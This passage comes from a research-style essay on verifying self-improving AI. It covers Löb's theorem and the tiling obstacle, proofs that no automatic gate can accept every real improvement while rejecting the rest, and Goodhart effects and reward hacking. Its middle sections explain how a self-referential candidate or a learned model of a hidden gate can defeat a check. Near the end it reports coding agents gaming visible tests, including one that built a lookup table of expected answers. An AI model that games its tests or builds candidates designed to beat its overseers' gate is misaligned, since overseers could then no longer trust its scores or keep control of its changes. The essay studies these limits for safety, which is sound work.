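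Automated provers have improved greatly since 2006, but a better prover only finds more of what follows from the axioms. If an axiom about the environment is false, a valid proof can lead to a harmful rewrite:

1. Axiom: running the motor at double speed never damages it.
2. Theorem: a rewrite that doubles the motor's speed has a higher utility than leaving the program as it is.

Suppose a robot moves 10 boxes an hour, has 100 hours left, and gets one point for each box. According to the axiom, the rewrite would let it move 2,000 boxes, and each hour of delay would reduce that total by 10. If this is the only rewrite available, the proof succeeds. But the motor actually burns out after five hours at double speed, so the robot moves 100 boxes instead of the 1,000 it would have moved without the rewrite. Theorem 4.1 doesn't prevent this, because it assumes that the axioms are consistent, not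 that they are true.

The machine can record observations as theorems, so a sensor reading that shows the motor has burnt out would contradict the axiom. Every statement follows from a contradiction, so the machine could then prove the target theorem for any rewrite.

Schmidhuber notes that probabilistic axioms avoid some of these contradictions, because an unlikely event does not refute a prediction that was less than certain. If the axiom gave the motor a 99% chance of surviving, the damage would not contradict it. But the machine would still have calculated the rewrite's expected value as 0.99 × 2,000 + 0.01 × 100 = 1,981 boxes and doubled the speed.

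Designers could weaken the environment axioms, for example by allowing many possible worlds and letting the machine learn which one it is in. Weaker axioms are less likely to be false, but the machine can prove fewer improvements from them. False axioms seem to be a more serious problem for control than unprovable improvements or slow searches, because they lead the machine to accept harmful changes, while the other two only make it miss good ones.

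### Löb's theorem

Even with true axioms, a machine has trouble approving a successor that will go on to make decisions by proof. Let T be a formal theory (a set of axioms with rules of inference) that is strong enough for arithmetic. Write T ⊢ φ for "T proves φ", and □φ for the same claim expressed as a statement inside T. People who rely on T usually believe that it is sound, meaning that everything it proves is true. In 1955 the logician Martin Löb published a theorem that limits how much of this belief T itself can prove:

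If T ⊢ (□φ → φ), then T ⊢ φ.

If T proves "if φ has a proof in T, then φ is true", then T already proves φ. T therefore cannot prove that its proofs of a statement are reliable unless it can already prove that statement.

The theorem follows from Gödel's second incompleteness theorem, by which no consistent theory of this kind can prove its own consistency. Suppose that T proves □φ → φ, and add "φ is false" to T as a new axiom. The enlarged theory proves that φ has no proof in T. It also proves that if φ has no proof in T, adding "φ is false" to T cannot cause a contradiction. The enlarged theory therefore proves its own consistency, so it is inconsistent. Since adding "φ is false" to T leads to a contradiction, T proves φ.

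Yudkowsky and Herreshoff (2013) connected this to self-modification in *Tiling Agents for Self-Modifying AI*. A "tiling" agent approves the construction of agents very similar to itself, with similar goals, so the pattern repeats like tiles on a floor. The most straightforward way to formalise such an agent runs into the difficulty now known as the Löbian obstacle.

*Problems of self-reference in self-improving space-time embedded intelligence* (Fallenstein and Soares, 2014) works through the obstacle with a simple agent that has a fallback action, such as standing still. A clever but untrusted component, the suggester, can propose another action along with a proof in T that its expected utility is at least as high as the fallback's. The agent checks the proof and takes the proposed action if the proof is valid. Otherwise, it takes the fallback. Anyone who believes that T is sound can see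 that the agent will do at least as well, in expectation, as it would by taking the fallback.

Suppose the suggester proposes replacing the agent with a successor that has the same design but a better suggester. The agent must prove that the successor will do no worse than standing still. By reading the successor's code, the agent can prove that the successor will either stand still or take an action that T proves is at least as good as standing still. The agent must still get from "T proves that the action is at least as good as standing still" to "the action is at least as good as standing still".

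To get from □φ to φ, the agent needs □φ → φ for every action the successor might take. But if T proved all of these implications, then by Löb's theorem it would also prove every φ, including that driving off a cliff is at least as good as standing still. A theory that describes cliffs correctly does not prove this, so the agent cannot approve the successor by this argument.

The agent could avoid the problem if it knew exactly what the successor would do, because it could then check each action itself. *Vingean Reflection* (Fallenstein and Soares, 2015) considers successors far more intelligent than the agent reasoning about them. An agent that could predict such a successor's actions in detail would already be as smart as the successor. Fallenstein and Soares call this the Vingean principle, and conclude that the agent has to reason about its successor abstractly. According to MIRI's *New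 report* (2015), they think the usual framework of expected utility maximisation fails to reflect the principle. This is also a problem for the realistic agent, which has to predict its successor's choices.

Adding an axiom to T that everything the extended system proves is true would make the system inconsistent, by Gödel's theorem. Fallenstein and Soares use the "procrastination paradox" to illustrate what could go wrong. An agent's goal is to press a button, no matter when. At each step it can press the button or do nothing, and doing nothing leaves its program unchanged. It reasons that if it waits, at the next step it will either press the button or have a proof that it will press it later. Because it trusts its own proofs, it concludes that it will press the button eventually either way, so it may as well wait. It reasons the same way at every step and never presses the button.

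An agent that uses ZFC, the standard axioms of set theory, cannot prove that its later reasoning is reliable. It therefore cannot justify waiting, so it presses the button. Fallenstein and Soares conclude that a good solution to the Löbian obstacle must not bring the paradox back.

### Ways around the obstacle

Yudkowsky and Herreshoff discuss a solution in which each successor uses a weaker theory. Let T₀ be ZFC. T₁ is T₀ plus axioms to the effect that whatever T₀ proves is true, T₂ adds the same for T₁, and so on. An agent that uses T₇ can approve a successor that uses T₆, which can approve one that uses T₅. The agent that uses T₀ cannot approve a successor in this way, so the series ends after seven rewrites, or after a thousand if it starts with T₁₀₀₀.

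Trust therefore weakens at each step, and a successor may be able to prove less than its predecessor even if it is faster or more skilful. The usual argument that all these theories are consistent also goes beyond ZFC by assuming that a very large infinite number, called a strongly inaccessible cardinal, exists.

Fallenstein and Soares consider another approach more promising. It uses an infinite sequence of sound theories that Fallenstein constructed in 2013. Each theory proves that the next one is reliable about statements of the form "for every ℓ, ψ(ℓ)", where a computer can check ψ(ℓ) for any particular ℓ. An example of ψ(ℓ) is "up to time ℓ, the AI does not destroy the world". Because the sequence is infinite, an agent can justify any number of rewrites.

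This trust does not extend to other kinds of statement, such as "I will press the button at some point", which no single check can refute. The restriction seems to block the procrastinating agent's argument, but it also excludes many goals that designers might want to express.

A comparison of expected utilities over an endless future doesn't have the required form either, but Fallenstein and Soares show how to rewrite it. They give each future step t a weight γₜ, with a finite total, and keep the utility uₜ between 0 and 1. An action a is at least as good as the fallback b exactly when the following holds for all numbers m and n:

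γ₀u₀(a) + … + γₘuₘ(a) + (γₘ₊₁ + γₘ₊₂ + …) ≥ γ₀u₀(b) + … + γₙuₙ(b).

The left side counts the highest possible utility for a at every step after m, while the right side counts no utility for b after step n. If a is worse than b, the inequality will fail for large enough m and n.

Suppose the weights are 1, 0.9, 0.81 and so on, adding up to 10, and *a* earns 0.5 per step while *b* earns 0.6. Their true values are 5 and 6. For m = n = 40, the left side is about 5.07 and the right side about 5.92, so the inequality fails, as it should. A computer can check any such case if it can calculate the utilities, weights and total weight exactly. Designers have to choose a goal that meets these conditions, but Fallenstein and Soares still describe a fully satisfying solution as an open problem.

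According to MIRI, Fallenstein and Soares acknowledge a more general limit in their 2015 paper, as they think real-world agents are unlikely to base their behaviour entirely on formal proofs. They study proof-based agents because these seem to be the best available formal model of abstract reasoning, and they hope the results will carry over to more realistic systems.

Other researchers use probabilistic reasoning instead of proof. *Understanding Trust* (Demski, Hsia and Rapoport, 2025) credits Stuart Armstrong with the observation that the Löbian obstacle does not apply to agents that reason probabilistically. Armstrong did not show that such agents would tile, but the paper sketches basic tiling results for agents that maximise expected utility, using several versions of updateless decision theory. Under that theory, roughly, an agent follows the plan that looked best before it had made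 any observations.

Using probabilities doesn't remove every difficulty. Paul Christiano and colleagues had earlier designed a system that used probabilities instead of proofs to avoid the obstacle. Fallenstein and Soares report that this system ran into the procrastination paradox in almost the same form.

### Does the obstacle stop the Gödel machine?

Fallenstein and Soares argue that it does. They treat the Gödel machine as a version of their own agent whose fallback is to continue as a Gödel machine. To rewrite itself into another Gödel machine with the same axioms, it would have to prove that those axioms are consistent, which it can't do. It could approve successors with weaker axioms, but that would lead back to the descending series of theories.

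They also argue that the machine cannot prove that any rewrite is strictly better than carrying on, because it cannot rule out that its own axioms are inconsistent. If they were, the unmodified machine might find a "proof" for any program, including the best one possible, so carrying on could be optimal as far as the machine can prove. If this argument is right, a Gödel machine with the original target theorem would never rewrite itself.

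Schmidhuber had argued earlier that undecidability is not a problem for the machine because it ignores improvements that it can't prove. He also thought it was easy to devise tasks whose target theorems have short proofs. In one of his examples, the machine starts with a long set-up phase that earns no reward, although it could earn the maximum reward by pressing a lever repeatedly.

This example seems to survive Fallenstein and Soares' objection. Suppose the machine has 100 steps left and the maximum reward is 1 a step. Pressing the lever from now on earns 100. Carrying on wastes at least the next step, so it can earn at most 99, even if the machine then finds the best possible program. The lever-pressing program also doesn't search for proofs, so the machine doesn't have to trust any.

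Schmidhuber gives another, weaker example when he suggests that it may be easy to prove that doubling the speed of part of the proof searcher is worth the small effort of making the change. People find this obvious because they believe that the searcher's proofs lead to real improvements. The machine cannot in general prove that its own axioms guarantee this, so it cannot rule out that a faster searcher would only reach a harmful rewrite sooner.

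A machine with a finite life could in principle check everything its successor might do, but this would usually take far too long. A version of Löb's theorem also holds for reasoners with limited resources, so limiting the length of proofs does not by itself remove the obstacle.

Both sides can be partly right. Theorem 4.1 describes the rewrites that a Gödel machine accepts, and it remains true even if the machine accepts none. The obstacle appears not to affect rewrites whose benefit the machine can calculate directly, such as the switch to pressing the lever. It blocks rewrites that leave later decisions to a successor's proofs, unless the machine accepts a weaker theory or a restricted kind of goal. Most rewrites in a long series of self-improvements leave later decisions to a successor.

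As of late 2026, nobody has built a full Gödel machine. Schmidhuber left open which useful theorems designers should add to the initial axioms so that a practical machine would not have to prove them. The Darwin Gödel Machine and related systems use the name but test candidates instead of proving that they are improvements.

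## Can any automatic check accept all real improvements and nothing else?

The Gödel machine misses every improvement it cannot prove. A gate that runs tests, asks a language model for a review, or combines several methods might do better. Moser and colleagues ask whether any automatic gate could accept every real improvement and nothing else.

### The model

In their model, an agent is a program, including any trained weights and the code that runs them. Every program is a finite string of symbols, so each one has a number, such as p or q. As before, J is the true score, which may be impossible to calculate. The gate V is also a program. It takes the current version p and a candidate q, and must always halt and output 1 to accept the candidate or 0 to reject it.

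A perfect gate would have two properties:

- Soundness: if V(p, q) = 1, then J(q) > J(p). The gate never accepts a candidate that isn't an improvement.
- Completeness: if J(q) > J(p), then V(p, q) = 1. The gate never rejects a real improvement.

No gate has both properties, even for a very simple true score (Theorem 1). This score is 1 if a program outputs 1 on input 0, and 0 if it outputs anything else or runs forever.

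### A candidate that does the opposite

Suppose someone claims to have a perfect gate V. Let p be a program that outputs 0, and let q be a program that does the following:

1. Run V on the pair (p, q).
2. If V accepts, output 0. If V rejects, output 1.

V always halts, so q does too. If V accepts q, then q outputs 0 and is no better than p, so V is not sound. If V rejects q, then q outputs 1 and is better than p, so V is not complete.

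The puzzling step is the first, because q needs its own complete code to give to the gate. It can't contain a quotation of all its code, since the quotation would be as long as q itself and leave no room for anything else. But it can rebuild the code from a template with a gap in it:

*Let x be the text "…". Put x, in quotation marks, into the gap in x, and call the result y. Run V on p and y. Output 0 if V accepts and 1 if V rejects.*

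We get q by filling the template's gap with the template itself. When q runs, x is the template, and y is the template with a copy of the template in its gap, so y is exactly the code of q.

Kleene's recursion theorem, a standard result in the theory of computation, shows that this construction always works. For any mechanical procedure f that turns one program into another, some program e computes the same function as f(e). Here, f turns any program e into one that runs V on p and e and outputs the opposite of the verdict.

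The same proof works for any score that depends only on what a program computes, provided that some program scores higher than another. The candidate then behaves like the worse program if V accepts it and like the better one if V rejects it.

Moser and colleagues acknowledge that Theorem 1 comes close to restating a theorem that Henry Rice published in 1953, but their proof also constructs, for any given gate, a specific candidate that defeats it. Rice's theorem covers any property that depends only on what a program computes, and that some programs have and others lack. It states that no procedure can correctly decide, for every program, whether it has such a property. Once p is fixed, "better than p" is such a property. Neither theorem covers properties of a program's text, so a gate can easily check whether a candidate has fewer than a thousand lines.

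### Searching, chance and secrecy

Theorem 2 shows that no procedure can guarantee finding an improvement in every list of proposals that contains one, even if it can read the code of the program that writes the list. A gate that always found one might have been useful even if it misjudged some candidates.

The proof uses a list whose first entry is a new candidate q and whose other entries are copies of p. When q runs, it carries out the search on this list and outputs 0 if the search picks q, and 1 otherwise. If the search picks q, then q is no better than p. If the search picks a copy of p or nothing, then q is an improvement that the search missed.

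Making the gate random doesn't help either. Proposition 1 covers a gate that flips coins and only has to be right with probability at least 2/3 on every pair. Suppose such a gate flips three coins before it answers. A computer can run it on all eight possible results and accept the candidate if the gate accepts in at least four. This new gate uses no randomness and is always right, because the original gate answers correctly on at least two thirds of the results. Theorem 1 rules out a gate that is always right, so the random gate can't exist. The same argument applies to any gate that halts whatever the coins show.

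Designers might instead hide the gate's code so that a self-modifying system can't build the candidate q. This may well stop a particular system, but a candidate that defeats the gate still exists, and the system could come across it another way. Moser and colleagues point out that a system can learn to predict a hidden gate from its past decisions, or from reviewers' comments if it can read them. The theorem also applies to a gate that remembers earlier candidates, since for each state of its memory some candidate defeats it.

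### What a time limit restores

Theorem 3 restores the guarantee for search by limiting how long each program may run, how many proposals the gate considers, and how long the system may take to write each one. Suppose the limits are one hour, 20 proposals and ten minutes. The gate runs the current version for up to an hour, then generates and runs the proposals one by one, and returns the first that scores higher than the current version within its hour. In the worst case this takes 24 hours and 20 minutes. The gate returns only candidates that score higher within the hour, and it finds one if the system writes every proposal in time and at least one scores higher.

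The self-referring candidate fails here because it runs out of time. To compute the gate's verdict, it has to run the gate, which in turn runs the candidate for up to an hour. The candidate is still running the gate when its own hour ends, so it scores 0 and the gate correctly rejects it. A faster way of predicting the verdict would not help. If p scores 0, the gate accepts q exactly when q outputs 1 within the hour, so if q could predict its own verdict in time and do the opposite, it would output 1 within the hour exactly when it did not, which is impossible. The time limits can differ between candidates, but the gate must be able to calculate them in advance.

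A gate of this kind can't always save time by reading a program instead of running it. Pérez-Acle (2026), in *No finite rulebook can certify every safe program*, considers gates that decide whether a program will perform a forbidden operation within T steps. He proves that any gate that is always right must take roughly T steps on some programs, even very short ones. His proof again uses a program that runs the gate on itself and then does the opposite of what the gate predicts. He also tested eight gates, each against a program written to defeat it, at eight values of T from 8 to 1,024. The gate that ran the program for all T steps was right every time, and the other seven were wrong every time.

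Checks can be slow even for systems that always halt. *AI Alignment Is Neither Solvable nor Sufficient* (2026) cites a proof by Agarwal that checking an alignment property over all inputs is NP-hard for feed-forward neural networks, which pass each input through a fixed series of layers. No known method for solving an NP-hard problem is fast in every case.

The guarantee in Theorem 3 covers only the time-limited score. With a one-hour limit, the gate may accept a candidate that solves every task within the hour and deletes the user's files in the second hour, and this decision would be correct under that score. The gate may also reject a rewrite that users would prefer but that needs eighty minutes. A longer limit would catch both cases but miss whatever happens after the new limit.

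Agents that interact with the world are harder to score exactly. Moser and colleagues extend Theorem 3 to them if the possible actions and observations are finite, the number of steps is fixed, computation at each step is limited, and the gate can calculate rewards and probabilities as exact fractions. The gate then checks every possible sequence of events. With ten possible observations at each of 20 steps, there could be 10²⁰ sequences, far too many to check in practice.

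Working gates therefore rely on samples. *Trustworthy Recursive Self-Improvement with Statistical Guarantees* proposes a gate called TRUST that limits the resulting errors. Each candidate starts with an evidence value of 1. The gate compares the candidate with the current version on one task after another, raising or lowering the value each time, and accepts the candidate if the value reaches a threshold. If the threshold is 20, a candidate that is worse by more than the designers tolerate has at most a 1 in 20 chance of passing. The gate sets the thresholds so that, on average, the share of accepted updates that are unacceptable stays below a chosen level.

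In tests on three benchmarks with two language models, an average of 45.59% of the updates accepted by a gate that only required a higher score were not real improvements, compared with 2.78% for TRUST. TRUST's guarantee assumes that reusing the same test tasks inflates a bad candidate's score by no more than a fixed amount, which designers have to estimate.

### Sound gates that miss improvements

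The second premise of the argument for a fixed criterion is that the system accepts only improvements. This requires soundness but not completeness, so Theorem 1 doesn't refute it. Either property is easy to achieve alone, since a gate that rejects everything is sound and one that accepts everything is complete. It is harder to build a sound gate that still lets a system improve.

A check that requires a proof of each improvement, like the Gödel machine's, accepts only real improvements if its proof system is sound. But Moser and colleagues show that such a check misses infinitely many improvements, whatever proof system it uses.

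To see why, consider the simple score, under which a program q that outputs 1 immediately is an improvement over every program p that never outputs 1. If each of these improvements had a proof, a computer could take any program p and run it while also going through all possible proofs one by one. Either p would eventually output 1, or the computer would eventually find a proof that q is better. The computer could therefore decide whether any given program outputs 1, which Rice's theorem rules out. The gate must miss infinitely many improvements, because if it missed only finitely many, designers could add those as special cases and it would miss none.

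In this example, the designers are uncertain about the current version, p. If they already knew that p outputs 0, a record of q's run would be enough to prove that q is better, and a gate that accepts such records would miss no improvement over p.

When a criterion forbids an operation forever, it can be uncertain whether a candidate meets it. Pérez-Acle gives the example of a program that searches for an even number greater than 2 that isn't the sum of two primes, and performs a forbidden operation if it finds one. Goldbach's conjecture is that no such number exists, and mathematicians have found none below 4 × 10¹⁸. But nobody has proved the conjecture, so no sound gate can currently certify the program as safe.

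He also shows how to construct a safe program that a given sound gate will reject. The program searches for a certificate of its own safety and performs the forbidden operation if it finds one. A sound gate can't certify it, so the program searches forever and does no harm. Its code is only slightly longer than that of the gate's proof checker. But the program does nothing useful, so nothing is lost by rejecting it. The proof doesn't establish how many valuable improvements a sound gate would reject.

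*Information-Theoretic Limits of Safety Verification for Self-Improving Systems* (Scrivens, 2026) compares two kinds of gate for separating safe changes from unsafe ones. One kind, a classifier, judges each change by a few of its features. If safe and unsafe changes can look alike, a stricter classifier also rejects more safe changes. In one example, a classifier that accepts only one in a million unsafe changes can accept at most about 87 in a million safe ones.

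The other kind of gate accepts a change only if it can prove the change is safe. Suppose the system's behaviour is at least a distance m from causing harm, and a change of size 1 in its parameters moves its behaviour by at most L. Any change smaller than m/L is then safe. In a test on the small language model GPT-2, this gate accepted 35.2% of the safe changes and no unsafe ones, but the result relied on an estimate of L, and an estimate that was too low could let an unsafe change through. The gate checks only safety, so designers would need another test for whether a safe change was an improvement.

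A sound gate may be good enough if it accepts the improvements that designers need most. Pérez-Acle proves that this is possible whenever a computer can check membership in some set of programs that contains everything the gate must accept and nothing it must reject. He cites the verifier for eBPF, a technology for running small extension programs inside an operating system's kernel. The verifier accepts only programs it can prove safe, and rejects some safe ones. A coding agent's gate could similarly accept only rewrites made from a list of steps that designers have proved to speed up a program without changing its results. That gate would exclude most of the changes that make self-modification attractive, such as new ways of approaching a problem.

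### How much the theorems matter in practice

Moser and colleagues say that their proof methods are classical and that their theorems describe the worst case. Every gate fails on some candidate, but it may never be given that candidate. The theorems don't show that self-improvement is impossible or that gates usually fail.

Pérez-Acle's simulations suggest that the problem is rare among ordinary programs, and he calls it "adversarial, not typical". He generated 2.2 million random programs of 4 to 24 instructions, of which about 1.6% performed a forbidden operation. A test that checked only the first eight steps caught all of the shortest offending programs but missed 30.2% of the longest. A test that checked 128 steps missed none.

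However, random programs are a poor model of the candidates that a self-modifying system would propose. Such a system writes its candidates to get them accepted, and it may learn from every rejection. Even if it doesn't understand the gate or intend to deceive anyone, it can end up with candidates that exploit the gate's mistakes. Its candidates probably fall somewhere between random programs and programs designed to defeat the gate, but neither paper measures where.

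In *The Unverifiability of Artificial General Intelligence (AGI) Alignment, Static and Dynamic*, Gumbau Mezquita (2026) uses Rice's theorem to prove that no algorithm can decide, for every safe system, whether it will still be safe after its next self-modification. He infers that only a system whose behaviour has stopped changing can have a lasting certificate of safety.

Rice's theorem rules out a checking method that works for all programs, but people can still prove things about a particular program, even one that changes itself. For example, if designers put a system inside a fixed shell that blocks a forbidden operation, and nothing inside can alter the shell, they may be able to prove that the operation will never happen, however much the system changes. Gumbau Mezquita counts such shells as a sacrifice because they limit what the system can become, but designers may be happy to accept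 that limit.

He also disputes a proposal by Melo and colleagues (2025) to avoid undecidability by building only systems that are finite and always halt. In his view, this lets one check a single fixed system but gives no guarantee covering every finite system it might become. Theorem 3 avoids this problem by checking each new candidate when it appears, though only for as long as the time limit allows.

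None of Moser and colleagues' theorems covers a gate that includes human review, because a person's judgement is not a program that always halts. Conitzer's doubts about human review still apply, but a reviewer can reject a rewrite for a reason that nobody thought to include in the score.

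## What happens when the criterion only approximates what people want?

Moser and colleagues' time-limited gate accepts only candidates with higher scores, but the coding agent's score is the number of tests passed, which is only a proxy for how well its programs serve users. The third premise, that doing well by the criterion is what people want, therefore depends on whether passing more tests still means serving users better once the system starts selecting for passed tests.

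The economist Charles Goodhart observed in 1975 that a statistical regularity tends to collapse once people use it for control, an observation now known as Goodhart's law. A candidate can score highly because it is good, because measurement error raises its score, or both. A gate that keeps only the highest-scoring candidates therefore selects for favourable errors as well as for quality, and stricter selection tends to increase the error in the winning score.

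### Four kinds of Goodhart effect

*Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law* (Manheim and Garrabrant, 2018) distinguishes four ways a score can diverge from a goal. Each could affect the coding agent, with its 200 tests and one-hour limit.

- Regressional: selecting for the score also selects for noise. Two rewrites are equally good, but the test machine happens to be less busy when it runs the second. The second finishes three more tasks within the hour and wins.
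- Extremal: at very high scores, the usual relation between score and goal no longer holds. An agent that passes all 200 tests in an hour spends 18 seconds on each task. Users also benefit from speed up to a point, but a version built around 18-second answers may be useless for a job that needs an afternoon.
- Causal: a change raises the score by a route that bypasses the goal. Better programmers normally pass more tests because of their skill. A rewrite that adds a file of hints about the 200 tasks raises the score and leaves the agent's skill as it was.
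- Adversarial: someone with a different goal takes advantage of the gate. The seller of a paid code library finds out which tasks the gate uses and tunes the library to them. The gate then favours rewrites that buy the library.

Manheim and Garrabrant consider the regressional effect unavoidable, because any inexact measure diverges from the goal among its highest values. It is also the mildest of the four kinds of Goodhart effect, which Garrabrant (2017) introduced in the blog post *Goodhart Taxonomy*. Garrabrant pointed out there that the candidate with the highest score is still the best choice if noise is the only problem. *Some Comments on “Goodhart Taxonomy”*, a response to the post, questions whether Goodhart's original law was about noise at all.

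### The best of a hundred candidates

To calculate how much noise worsens the selection, suppose that each of 100 candidates has a true score V and a measurement error X. The two are independent, and both follow the standard normal distribution, the bell curve with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. The gate measures only their sum, U = V + X, and keeps the candidate with the highest U.

The highest of 100 draws from a standard normal distribution is about 2.51 on average. U has a variance of 1 + 1 = 2, so its standard deviation is √2, or about 1.41. The winning score is therefore about 1.41 × 2.51 ≈ 3.5 on average. Since V and X vary equally, each accounts on average for half of any given score:

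E[V | U = u] = u/2.

The winner's expected true score is therefore about 1.8.

The score overstates the winner's quality by a factor of two, and a gate that measured V directly would have found a candidate worth 2.5. But a candidate picked at random is worth 0 on average, so selecting by the noisy score still achieves about 70% of the possible gain. Comparing more candidates raises the expected true score further, although it also widens the gap between the score and the true score. With 10,000 candidates, the expected score is about 5.4 and the expected true score about 2.7.

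### Errors with heavy tails

This result depends on how often large errors occur. A distribution is heavy-tailed if, as x grows, the chance of a value above x falls more slowly than any decaying exponential function. Suppose the gate scores rewrites by how much faster they run, and a faulty timer occasionally records a time close to zero. Most measurements will be nearly right, but a few will show a rewrite running thousands of times faster than it does.

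The Cauchy distribution is a standard example. It looks like a bell curve in the middle, but the chance of a value above x falls only in proportion to 1/x. If X follows this distribution and V is still normal, the median winning score among 100 candidates is about 46. Almost all of that is error, because a true score near 46 is practically impossible. A score of 46 is also weak evidence of whether V was 1 or −1, because the errors required, 45 and 47, are almost equally likely. The winner's expected true score is about 0.06.

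| Candidates compared | Expected true score with normal error | Expected true score with Cauchy error |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 6 | 0.90 | 0.45 |
| 100 | 1.77 | 0.06 |
| 10,000 | 2.72 | less than 0.01 |

With Cauchy errors, the gate does best when it compares about six candidates. Beyond that number, each additional candidate is more likely to add a huge error than a real improvement.

Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024), in *Catastrophic Goodhart*, prove a general result for a gate that accepts any candidate whose measured score exceeds a threshold. They assume that the measurement error is independent of the true score. If the error has a sufficiently heavier tail than the true score, the expected true score of an accepted candidate returns toward that of a random candidate as the threshold rises. If the error has a light enough tail, as a normal distribution does, and true scores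 have no upper limit, the expected true score grows without limit.

The Cauchy gate ends up no better than picking at random, but it never does worse. El-Mhamdi and Hoang (2024), in *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment*, call this a weak Goodhart's law, and call it strong when further optimisation harms the goal. They prove that the tail of the discrepancy between measure and goal determines which one applies.

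Kwa and colleagues looked for heavy tails in the scores that two reward models gave to 30,000 strings of random tokens and 16,000 texts written by a chatbot. Reward models are language models trained to predict how highly people would rate a text. Most of the distributions looked close to normal, and one was ambiguous. This suggests that the errors are light-tailed but doesn't prove it, because the researchers could observe only the scores, not the errors.

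They also doubt that errors are independent of true scores in practice. In one of their examples, a gate measures very good and very bad candidates exactly, but its errors have a standard deviation of 2 for mediocre candidates, whose true scores lie between −1 and 1. These errors are light-tailed and average zero at every true score. Yet at very high thresholds, nearly every accepted candidate is a mediocre one with a large positive error, so its true score is at most 1 however high the threshold is.

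This kind of dependence may explain an earlier finding. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) found in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* that optimising for a small reward model's score eventually made the outputs worse. Kwa and colleagues suspect that outputs with large errors tend to have features that people dislike, because the reward models they tested seemed light-tailed. Gao and colleagues describe a milder case, in which a reward model learns to favour long answers because informative answers are often long. Selecting by its score then produces longer answers that are no more informative.

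The coding agent's score can't exceed 200, so no single faulty measurement can dominate it by a factor of thousands. But this limit doesn't help when the error depends on the candidate. A rewrite with a hint for every task could score 200 even if it could do nothing else.

### Can any proxy be safe from gaming?

Researchers usually call gaming "reward hacking". In *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*, Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022) asked when designers can rule it out. They score policies by their expected total reward. A proxy is hackable if it ranks one policy above another and the true score ranks them the other way round. If no such pair exists, the proxy is unhackable, and switching to a policy with a higher proxy score can never lower the true score.

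Suppose users value correctness and security equally, so the true score is their sum, while the proxy measures only correctness. A rewrite raises correctness from 50 to 60 and lowers security from 50 to 30, so the proxy rises by 10 while the true score falls by 10. Adding security to the proxy at half weight would prevent this mistake, since the proxy would stay the same. But the proxy would still rise after a rewrite that raised correctness by 10 and lowered security by 15. If the system can make every small trade-off between the two, the only way to prevent all such mistakes is to give security exactly the weight that users give it, so that the proxy ranks policies as the true score does.

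Skalse and colleagues prove a general version of this in their Theorem 1. If the available policies include all small variations around some policy, then a proxy can be unhackable only if it ranks all the available policies exactly as the true score does, or if either score rates them all equally. The problem remains even if we consider only policies that already score well on the proxy.

The result is different when the number of policies is finite. If three versions of a program have true scores of 10, 20 and 30, a proxy that gives them 1, 2 and 2 is unhackable because it never ranks a worse version above a better one, even though it scores the second and third equally. Theorem 2, which *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* (2026) restates in corrected form, says that a finite set of policies always has an unhackable proxy that is neither trivial nor equivalent to the true score. The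 correction excludes sets of policies whose frequencies of reaching each situation, plotted as points, all lie on a single line. The 2026 paper also proves a similar impossibility result for agents that plan with a learned model of the world, but it has no matching guarantee for finite sets.

The second theorem may apply to the coding agent, since there are only finitely many programs below a given length, but it doesn't give the agent's designers a way to find an unhackable proxy without already knowing the true scores.

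The definition is also strict, as *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (2025) notes. In the example above, the score with normal errors ranks one in four pairs of candidates in the wrong order, so it is clearly hackable, but selecting by it still gained about 1.8. Skalse and colleagues' theorems therefore rule out a guarantee for most proxies, and the third premise can hold only approximately. Whether the approximation is good enough depends on which errors a particular system finds, which only experiments can show.

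### Coding agents and visible tests

Three studies by the company Weco AI compare scores that coding agents could see while working with scores hidden from them. *SpecBench* (Zhao, Srikanth and colleagues, 2026) reprints the earliest study, *Reward Hacking in Self-Improving Code Agents*, as an appendix. Despite the study's title, its agents rewrote other programs rather than their own code, so it is more about selecting by a proxy than about self-modification.

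Zhao and colleagues tested agents on two benchmarks. On 43 KernelBench tasks, the agents had to speed up kernels, small programs that run on graphics processors. They could see how fast a kernel ran by itself, while the hidden score was how fast a whole model trained when it used the kernel. On ten ALE-Bench tasks, which cover problems such as scheduling and packing, the agents saw their results on a limited set of cases, and the hidden score used the full set. The experiments covered three language models in five configurations, with 100 steps per run and three runs for each task.

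In 73.8% of the KernelBench optimisations and 46.8% of the ALE-Bench ones, the visible score improved and the hidden score did not. On KernelBench, the gap between the share of tasks with a visible improvement and the share with a hidden one grew from 26.4 percentage points at step 10 to 57.8 at step 100. One would expect something similar from the best-of-100 example, because each step adds candidates to choose from and so makes a favourable error easier to find.

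Some of these cases may be harmless. If a kernel takes up only 1% of training time, doubling its speed barely affects the total, and a small measurement error could make training appear slower. The study would count this real improvement as reward hacking, along with much more serious failures such as a kernel that crashed during training.

*SpecBench* tests larger projects. Its 30 tasks range from a program that reads JSON data to an operating system kernel, with reference solutions of about 1,500 and 110,000 lines of code respectively. The agents receive a written specification and tests that check one feature at a time. The hidden tests combine these features but add no requirements beyond the specification, so a program that meets the specification should pass both sets of tests.

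Across about 2,000 runs, the agents passed nearly all visible tests but often did much worse on the hidden ones. The 90th percentile of the gap between visible and hidden scores, the level exceeded in one run out of ten, rose by about 27 percentage points for every tenfold increase in program length, although length was only a rough predictor (R² = 0.21).

The clearest case of gaming came from a task to build a C compiler. One agent ran the test programs through an existing compiler and wrote a 2,900-line lookup table of the correct answers. The table passed 97% of the visible tests and none of the hidden ones. The same run had already produced a real compiler, which passed 53% of the visible tests and 43% of the hidden ones. The search procedure chose the table because it scored higher on the visible tests. A correctly working gate with a fixed criterion would have made the same choice.

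Zhao and colleagues found that deliberate tricks like this were rare. More often, the agents built features that worked separately but failed together. One database program passed all the visible tests but only 35% of the hidden ones, because its functions for joining and grouping tables did not share information. This may show a lack of skill more than gaming. Stronger models had smaller gaps between visible and hidden test scores, which fits that explanation. Either way, a program that doesn't work can score high on the visible tests and mislead designers who rely on them.

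A gap can also arise under close supervision. Zhao and colleagues tested a 186,000-line C compiler that Anthropic's model Claude Opus 4.6 had written with continuous human guidance. It passed 97.8% of *SpecBench*'s visible tests and 83.3% of the hidden ones. Most of the difference came from invalid programs that the compiler accepted when it should have rejected them. The large test suite that guided its development contained only valid programs, so the compiler could pass it without learning to reject invalid ones.

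### A series of agents that gamed less

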